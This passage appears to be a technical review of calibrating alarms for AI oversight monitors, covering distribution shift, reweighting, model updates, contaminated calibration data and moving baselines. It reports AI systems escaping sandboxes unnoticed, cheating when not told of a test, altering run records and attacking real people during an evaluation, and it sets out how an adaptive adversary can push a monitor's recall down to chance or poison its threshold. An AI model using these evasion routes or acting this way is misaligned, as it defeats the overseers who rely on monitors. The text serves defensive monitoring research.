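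An overseer can notice this by counting alarms. If transcripts are independent and the true rate is 1%, the count would rarely fall below 70 by chance. But if a shift lowers only the scores of misbehaving transcripts, the number of false alarms stays the same, so the overseer can't detect the shift from benign data.

### Four activation monitors with frozen thresholds

Thresholds can fail to transfer even if nobody changes the monitor or the model it watches. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao tested monitors that read a language model's activations in four settings:

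- Models Under Pressure, where the monitor judges whether a request is high-stakes.
- LASR, where it predicts whether a model will refuse a request.
- AgentDojo, where it predicts whether an agent will obey an instruction that an attacker planted in a tool's output.
- ST-WebAgentBench, where it predicts whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task.

The monitors learned their scores from labelled examples. Gao then set the thresholds on separate benign units, aiming for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was within the target, and froze them before the test. The table gives the results for the main activation monitor in each setting.

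| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUROC | False alarms and recall, 5% target | False alarms and recall, 10% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

ST-WebAgentBench had too few benign units to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate, so the alarm never went off. Gao doesn't count this as a rate of zero.

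On AgentDojo, the threshold for the 10% target was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the true false-alarm rate would have been at most 8.9%, with 95% confidence. But 14 of the 75 benign test cases set off the alarm. If the distributions had been the same, the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%, allowing for luck in both sets, so the sets probably differed in some way. They involved different user tasks, but the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the extra false alarms.

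The choice of alarm unit may have contributed. An AgentDojo case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and its benign score was the highest score among the safe attempts. Gao later used fewer attempts per case to recalibrate a monitor that combined activations with the visible text. The monitor's false-alarm rate was between 10.6% and 11.8% with one, three or five attempts, compared with 20% with ten.

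The test also showed how little a high AUROC can mean for an alarm. A second AgentDojo monitor averaged the activations over the whole request. Its AUROC on single attempts was 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The threshold there was the second-highest calibration score, so two benign cases had scored at least as high as all 38. (The plan had called for at least 40 unsafe cases, so Gao labels the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support.)

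Gao separates three things an alarm needs: enough benign units to certify a threshold, misbehavior that scores above that threshold, and new work that resembles the calibration work. More calibration data directly helps only with the first. ST-WebAgentBench had too few units. Models Under Pressure and LASR had enough, and their false-alarm rates stayed within the targets, but many of the cases the alarm was meant to catch scored below the threshold. AgentDojo also had enough units, but at the 5% setting almost no unsafe cases scored high enough, and at the 10% setting the threshold didn't transfer.

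### New templates and a new learning rate

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a filter for email agents. It measures how much an agent's reply overlaps with the emails the agent has read, to catch malicious instructions that copy themselves from one message to the next. Xiao raised the filter's threshold until it flagged none of 192 legitimate calibration replies, then tested it on replies to requests written from new templates, with source emails in new formats. It flagged 15 of 192 replies by GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 by GPT-6.1 Sol (36%).

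The templates and formats changed together, so Xiao can't say which caused the false alarms. An earlier test, where calibration and test replies shared templates, had no false alarms.

Some of Luna's false alarms could be bad luck. The 192 calibration replies came from 24 templates. If all eight replies from a template scored alike, the calibration set would amount to 24 independent units. Even without any shift, the true false-alarm rate would then exceed 7.8% about one time in seven, but it would almost never reach 36%.

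The filter also lost most of its recall at the higher threshold. At the default setting, it caught 11 of the 19 replies by Luna that passed a working malicious instruction on to later agents, but after calibration it caught only one.

The same problem affects monitors that check models instead of transcripts. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of clean fine-tuned models. The alarm threshold was the highest score among held-out clean models. Khilar trained two other clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weights changed by a different amount during training. They scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold and set off the alarm.

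Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's weight changes to a standard size before computing the score. False alarms fell from two in six clean models to none, and the monitor still detected every backdoored model in that test. But six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. This kind of fix works when the overseer can identify a harmless source of variation and remove it from the score.

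### Calibrating on the right mix of work

The simplest protection is a calibration set that resembles the work the agent will do. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including code and creative writing, instead of one. Recalibrating on a representative mix lowered it to 2.6%. Real traffic could be harder still, because Leong had first removed the prompts that the classifier rated as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing prompts.

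A set of benign examples stops being representative when the proportions of different kinds of work change. In an earlier example, an alarm went off for 10% of browsing transcripts and no coding transcripts, and browsing made up a tenth of the work. If browsing grows to half of the work, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%. If each kind of task had its own threshold, set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the overall rate would stay at 1%.

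Separate thresholds are valid only while the work within each class stays the same. The overseer also can't set a threshold for a new kind of task before collecting enough benign transcripts of it, at least 99 for a 1% target. Until then, people could read every transcript of the new kind, which would also supply the calibration set.

### Reweighting old transcripts

If the overseer knows how the mix has changed, they can reuse the old calibration set by giving more weight to the transcripts that have become more common. Let w(x) be the number of times as common a transcript x is in the new benign work as in the old. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, use these weights to test for outliers. *ConfHit* (2026) writes out their p-value for scores on which low values are unusual. When high values are unusual, it becomes

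p = (w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration transcripts with Sᵢ ≥ S(x)) / (w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over all calibration transcripts).

Shuffling the new transcript in with the calibration transcripts shows why this works. Under exchangeability, every transcript in the mix is equally likely to be the new one. After a shift, a transcript's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight. The p-value is the sum of these chances over all transcripts that score at least as high as the new one.

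Suppose an overseer has 900 coding transcripts and 100 browsing transcripts, and the new work is half coding and half browsing. Each coding transcript gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each browsing transcript gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Nine of the browsing transcripts and none of the coding transcripts score at least as high as a new browsing transcript. The ordinary p-value is 10/1,001, or just under 0.01, which would set off an alarm with a 1% threshold. The weighted p-value is (5 + 45)/(5 + 500 + 500), or about 0.05, which is too high to set it off.

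Reweighting assumes the weights are right. The overseer usually has to estimate them, and *Beyond Validity* (2026) notes that estimated or capped weights come with no guarantee. Reweighting also assumes, as Hennhöfer and colleagues explain, that everything in the new work could already have occurred in the old work. If no calibration transcript involves a calendar, reweighting can't show what benign calendar work looks like.

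Uneven weights also reduce the effective amount of data. By a standard measure, the 1,000 transcripts in the example are equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted ones, and the smallest possible p-value for a browsing transcript is 0.005 instead of 0.001.

The overseer should also estimate the weights only from things the agent doesn't control, such as the user's request. An overseer who compares whole transcripts instead will count misbehavior that has become common as part of the new mix, and will give more weight to old transcripts that resemble it.

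### Where reweighting collapsed

Leong tested reweighting on four safety classifiers, which label prompts as safe or unsafe. After detecting a shift, the method produced a set of possible labels for each prompt, designed to include the correct label 90% of the time. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones using the classifier's internal activations. The table shows how often the set contained the correct label before and after a shift to paraphrased harmful prompts.

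| Classifier | Before the shift | After, without reweighting | After, with reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting helped only DeBERTa. It also raised DeBERTa's figure from 82.5% to 98.5% when the new prompts came from public collections of jailbreaks, but added only two percentage points when an attacker had optimized the new prompts against DeBERTa.

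For the other three classifiers, every old prompt ended up with the same weight. Each prompt's activations contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred prompts. With so many numbers and so few prompts, a model can separate almost any two groups perfectly, even if they come from the same source. The model used for weighting therefore treated every old prompt as completely unlike the new ones and gave it a weight near zero. Leong's method then raised all of these weights to its minimum of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, a common check, the effective sample size, came out at its maximum of 300, which would usually be a good sign.

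Leong then reduced the activations to the 32 directions in which they varied most. For the shift to public jailbreaks, this raised the figure from about 55% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to about 90% for ShieldGemma. With 128 directions, the weights of both classifiers collapsed again. Leong didn't repeat this test for the other shifts.

An overseer can detect this kind of collapse by testing the model that estimates the weights on transcripts it hasn't seen. When Leong split ordinary prompts into two random groups, the model separated them with 94% accuracy in training, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to chance. If the separation holds up on new transcripts, the old and new work may really have nothing in common, in which case reweighting can't help.

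These results are only a rough guide to how reweighting would work for an alarm. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so the correct labels changed along with the prompts, which reweighting isn't designed to correct for.

### Martingales that adapt

WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, uses weighted p-values in a martingale so that mild changes in the inputs don't set off the alarm. It runs a main martingale, which tests a score that compares each outcome with a model's prediction, and a second one, which tests whether the inputs have changed. When the second martingale passes a threshold, WATCH starts estimating weights and uses them in the main one.

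For an agent, the input could be the user's request and the outcome could be what the agent did. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the agent has probably started responding differently to the same kinds of request. If both martingales raise an alarm, the requests have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct.

Prinster and colleagues tried this on medical spending data, changing the mix of patients in a way that didn't make the predictions less reliable. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one did not. On photographs, the weighted martingale ignored slight changes in brightness and raised an alarm when the changes were severe. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed in the medical data, the weighted martingale detected it almost as quickly as the ordinary one, after an average of 116 observations compared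 with 115.

The guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are correct, so an alarm may mean only that the weights are wrong. It also assumes that each new observation doesn't depend on the order of the earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding a counterexample to an earlier version of their theorem. A conversation in which the user responds to the agent's last message may not satisfy this condition.

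WATCH can also adapt to changes that the overseer would want to know about. If more users start asking for help with break-ins, the inputs have changed, and the main martingale may adjust to them as it would to a new group of patients. The overseer should therefore also investigate alarms from the input martingale.

### Adding harmless alarms to the benign data

When reviewers find that a flagged transcript is harmless, the overseer can use it to teach the monitor that such work is normal. Using 20 Swahili conversations in this way removed most of the false alarms on Swahili. The method assumes that reviewers can recognize misbehavior, since the monitor learns to ignore any misbehavior they mistake for harmless work.

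The overseer should add these transcripts to the data used for fitting the score, not to the calibration set. Suppose the overseer has 1,000 calibration transcripts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, and adds 100 flagged transcripts that turned out to be harmless. All 100 came from the top 1% of benign scores, so about 110 of the 1,100 calibration scores now come from that top 1%. The new threshold is the 11th-highest score, which lowers the true false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. If misbehavior raises the score by three standard deviations, recall falls from 75% to 46%. After refitting the score, the overseer should calibrate on a fresh random sample of benign transcripts, whether or not they set off the old alarm.

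### After a model update

A new model version can change every transcript at once. Duan (2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*) trained simple classifiers, or monitors, on the activations of two language models to detect things like harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models without changing the monitors. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced a monitor's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Monitors for personal information were the most fragile, and those for refusals were the most stable.

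At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the median loss of recall across all updates was 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on what the monitor was meant to detect. Recalibrating the threshold can't recover this loss, because recall before and after each update was already measured at the same false-alarm rate. An overseer with only benign transcripts couldn't measure the loss, since measuring recall requires examples of misbehavior.

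The updated models' activations usually still contained the information the monitors needed, and new classifiers that Duan trained on them recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the activations without any labels repaired all 111 degraded monitors that Duan tried to repair. An overseer should therefore repair or refit the score after each fine-tuning, and only then recalibrate the threshold.

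The overseer can set a threshold before release by running the new model on a random sample of past tasks. This assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones and that someone has checked the new transcripts for misbehavior, which the update may have caused.

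## When the monitored system adapts to the alarm

The changes described so far were unrelated to the alarm, but an adaptive adversary chooses its behavior to evade it. The adversary may be the monitored system or a person steering it. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because benign transcripts stay the same. But recall can fall to the false-alarm rate, making the alarm no better than flagging transcripts at random.

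### The worst-case argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The false-alarm guarantee covers only benign transcripts. It puts no limit on how misbehaving ones score.
2. An adaptive adversary chooses the distribution Q of its misbehaving transcripts, and can do so after the overseer has fixed the score and the threshold.
3. The adversary can do the harm it wants in transcripts that look to the monitor exactly like benign ones.

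If all three hold, the adversary can make Q equal to the benign distribution P, at least in everything the monitor records. The set A of transcripts that set off the alarm then has the same probability under both, so

recall = Q(A) = P(A) = α.

When the total variation distance between benign and harmful behavior is zero, the earlier ceiling limits recall to α, the false alarm rate, for every score. Flagging at random with probability α always achieves this recall, so α is also the best recall that anyone can guarantee in the worst case. An alarm with a fixed threshold can do worse, with zero recall if the adversary knows the score and can do its harm below the threshold.

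### Harm that can't look ordinary

Some harm requires unusual actions. An agent that keeps a company's books can misstate a figure during normal work, but to copy the customer database it has to open it, which bookkeeping doesn't normally involve.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no method is guaranteed to learn to detect unfamiliar data for every distribution, so any guarantee needs conditions on the data. According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), error-free detection is impossible if normal and abnormal data overlap, but a detector can learn the task if a fixed distance separates them. An adversary will remove that separation if it can cause the harm through behavior close to normal.

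The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a monitor on models that tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. The monitor read the models' actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that the monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. In the weakest sandbox, though, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The protection a monitor gives therefore depends partly on how hard the overseer has made the harmful act.

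The adversary may also not know what the monitor's score measures. It wouldn't need to know if it could imitate ordinary work perfectly, but a real imitation will be off in some respects, and the adversary can't tell which of them matter. Current systems don't seem to be good at hiding. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, observes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning and logs. In one case that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although it took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. Incidents that an agent hid well would be missing from this record.

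Keeping to ordinary-looking work can also limit the harm a system does. If a plan takes many transcripts, and each has an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance that at least one does is 63% after 100 transcripts and 95% after 300. A reviewer still has to recognize the problem in the flagged transcript. This cumulative chance doesn't help when one transcript is enough to do the harm, as with a single deliberate security hole, which Feng and colleagues' monitors almost never caught.

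### Misbehavior in the calibration set

The threshold depends on transcripts that the monitored system wrote, so an adversary can also influence the alarm during calibration. Misbehavior can also get into the calibration set by accident, because it may go unnoticed in stored transcripts for months, as the fourth break-in that Anthropic discovered did.

Accidental contamination usually makes a conformal alarm go off too rarely. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, mixed outliers into the fitting and calibration data of six image datasets. They set alarms with a target false-alarm rate of 1% and tried two ways of cleaning the calibration set. The table gives the average false-alarm rates.

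| Share of outliers | No cleaning | Highest scores removed without checking | Outliers removed after checking the 50 highest scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

An alarm calibrated on clean data would have caught about twice as many outliers as one calibrated on data containing 5% outliers. Checking the 50 highest-scoring calibration examples and removing the outliers among them recovered most of this loss. Removing the highest-scoring examples without checking them also threw out strange but normal ones, which made the threshold too low. Checking 50 random examples and calibrating only on the normal ones didn't work, because an alarm with a 1% false alarm rate needs at least 99 normal examples.

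The proof explains why contamination tends to quiet the alarm. Suppose the calibration set contains n₀ benign transcripts and n₁ misbehaving ones, and let F be the expected share of the misbehaving ones that score at or below the threshold. Then

false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F).

The right-hand side is below α whenever F is less than 1 − α. For a 1% alarm, this condition holds when more than 1% of the misbehaving calibration transcripts score above the threshold, which is likely if the score works reasonably well and nobody is trying to evade detection. Bashari and colleagues warn that an adversary could break this condition by keeping its scores low, and the proof then no longer guarantees a false alarm rate at or below α.

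However, the excess would be small. If every misbehaving transcript scores low, F is 1 and the limit becomes α(n₀ + n₁ + 1)/(n₀ + 1). With α = 1%, 950 benign transcripts and 50 misbehaving ones, the limit is 1.05%.

An adversary can gain more from a handful of very high scores, which can raise the threshold a lot. Odd but harmless work raises the threshold as much as misbehavior does, and a reviewer checking for misbehavior would leave it in the calibration data.

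### Why tests make a poor calibration set

Overseers could collect clean data from tests, where they control the tasks and can check the results. The guarantee then requires test transcripts to be exchangeable with real ones, which they aren't if the model can tell a test from real use and acts differently.

Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs. Models can also tell evaluations from real use fairly well when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

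An AUROC of 0.89 is possible only if the total variation distance between evaluation and real transcripts is at least 0.53. The earlier bound for distribution shift would then allow an alarm set to a 1% false-alarm rate to go off for 54% of real benign transcripts. The actual rate could be far lower. Part of the distance comes from the tasks, since the evaluations contained more short questions and the real transcripts more coding. An overseer could reduce that part by matching the tasks more closely.

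Borrowing real transcripts from another model creates a different problem. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested in this way judged real transcripts by Claude to be less test-like than those by GPT or Gemini models. A score might pick up the same differences in style.

Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave better or worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a situation that invited cheating, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls these results very tentative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the belief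 can also make behavior worse. It examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

If a model is more careful in tests than in real use, and its benign transcripts score lower there, a threshold set on tests will give too many false alarms in real use, which reviewers will notice. If the model is more erratic in tests and its benign transcripts score higher there, the threshold will be too high, and the alarm will miss more misbehavior without any visible sign.

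Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that support this. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found that only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that the awareness models expressed in words had little effect on what they did. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated research work inside an AI lab so closely that the older models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were near chance at telling it from real coding work.

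An overseer can partly check whether a model recognizes tests by comparing how often it mentions being tested during tests and during real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for its model except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, but cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for each of the six models studied, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations.

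### Fixed and moving baselines

Even a clean calibration set becomes outdated if agents keep learning. An overseer could compute control limits from recent behavior only, but the limits would then adjust to misbehavior too. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies this problem in groups of agents that learn from each other.

Helm and colleagues simulated five agents built on GPT-4o-mini, each with a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed occasionally, like the answer to a question about the weather. At each step, every agent asked another agent five questions and could store the replies. The researchers summarized the group's answers at each step as one number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart.

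Agents that never updated their memories fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, so learning was necessary. The chart signaled repeatedly when its limits were fixed from steps 100 to 300, even though the agents were only adapting to the changes. It rarely signaled when the limits were computed from the previous 200 steps instead.

Helm and colleagues then had one agent start giving a fixed phrase instead of real answers. When it switched quickly, the moving chart signaled clearly. When it switched gradually, the limits moved along with the group's answers, and the chart mostly failed to signal the change. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the quick switch and ended up higher than after the gradual one.

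A short proof explains why a moving baseline absorbs any lasting change. The chart signals when

|S(t) − m| > ks,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the last w values and k sets the width of the limits. Suppose every value rises by δ from some step onward. Once w steps have passed, all the values in the window have risen by δ too. S(t) and m are both higher by δ, their difference is the same as before, and s hasn't changed. The chance of a signal is therefore back to the false-alarm rate, however large δ is.

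A chart with limits at three standard deviations stops signaling a large jump well before the new values fill the window, because mixing old and new values inflates the window's standard deviation. If a share f of the window comes from after the jump, the new values lie about √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the window's mean, which is less than 3 once f passes 10%. With a window of 200, even an enormous jump causes signals for only about 20 steps, so an overseer who dismisses the first ones as a glitch may get no more. A CUSUM with a moving reference also adapts to the change, though it keeps whatever it accumulated while the change was entering the window.

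Helm and colleagues describe a trade-off between avoiding extra false alarms when agents learn from real changes and detecting drift caused by an adversary. A moving baseline achieves only the first goal, and a fixed baseline achieves only the second. They prove that, with a moving baseline, enough misbehaving agents can shift the group's behavior by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the chance of an alarm at each step arbitrarily close to the false-alarm rate.

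The proof assumes that, without misbehavior, the charted values are independent draws from one continuous distribution without heavy tails. It also assumes that the shift grows in proportion to the amount of misbehavior and becomes more predictable as more agents take part, and that rare misbehavior has only a small effect at each step. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the values aren't independent draws from an unchanging distribution even in their own simulation, and that they assumed the link between misbehavior and the chart rather than deriving it. A fixed baseline detects adversarial drift only if the drift changes the charted number.

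They conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can achieve both goals against every adversary. Their simulated adversary didn't respond to the monitor, so the experiments don't test how an adaptive adversary would do.

Larger simulations that replaced the language model with a simple rule suggest that a few agents can influence many others. In a network of 100,000 agents with about 1,000 contacts each, 100 misbehaving agents got their phrase into the memories of 57% of the others, but the moving chart signaled no more often than in networks without misbehaving agents. With only 50 questions in circulation, a single misbehaving agent reached every other agent in networks of all sizes. In networks of 1,000 or more, the chart then signaled 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as normal, an increase that an overseer could easily miss.

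### Defenses and what they cost

An overseer can run a fixed chart beside the moving one to catch slow drift. Suppose the mean score rises by a thousandth of a standard deviation per transcript. The average of the last 200 transcripts lags only about 0.1 standard deviations behind, so the moving chart shows almost no change. After 3,000 transcripts, the mean is three standard deviations from the fixed reference. The fixed chart will also signal when agents have learned something useful, so a person has to find out what caused the drift before approving a new reference. That person can use information that neither chart contains, such as a list of new customers and software updates.

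A monitored system will find it harder to satisfy several different kinds of score at once than to satisfy one. In a May 2026 report, AISI examined five sources of evidence for oversight, including behavior, written reasoning and internal activations. An agent's activations may reveal misbehavior even when its actions look routine. But these sources can weaken together. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI found agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

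Random audits are the only one of these defenses whose detection rate the adversary can't lower by changing how its transcripts score. They only slightly reduce recall on misbehavior that isn't adapted to the alarm. Suppose reviewers can read 1% of benign transcripts, and they use a tenth of this capacity for random picks and the rest for the highest scores. Recall for misbehavior that raises the score by three standard deviations falls from 75% to 74%. If an agent spreads a plan over 1,000 ordinary-looking transcripts, reviewers have a 63% chance of reading at least one of them. Their chance of reading a single harmful transcript is only one in 1,000, so audits work best against harm that builds up slowly. The agent must also be unable to predict which transcripts reviewers will pick.

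Vetting the calibration set takes less work than reviewing every transcript, because only high scores can raise the threshold. The proof for the method that checks the highest scores holds for at most α(n + 1) checks, so an overseer with a 1% target needs about 5,000 calibration transcripts to make 50 checks. Reviewers should also ask why the harmless transcripts among the highest scores are so strange, since an adversary could have put them there.

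All of these defenses assume that the transcripts are accurate. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that agents running GPT-6 Astra had tried to alter their own run records, though METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Rein recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input and protecting the systems that record them like any other critical security system. In a calibrated alarm, the stored calibration scores and the threshold need the same protection.
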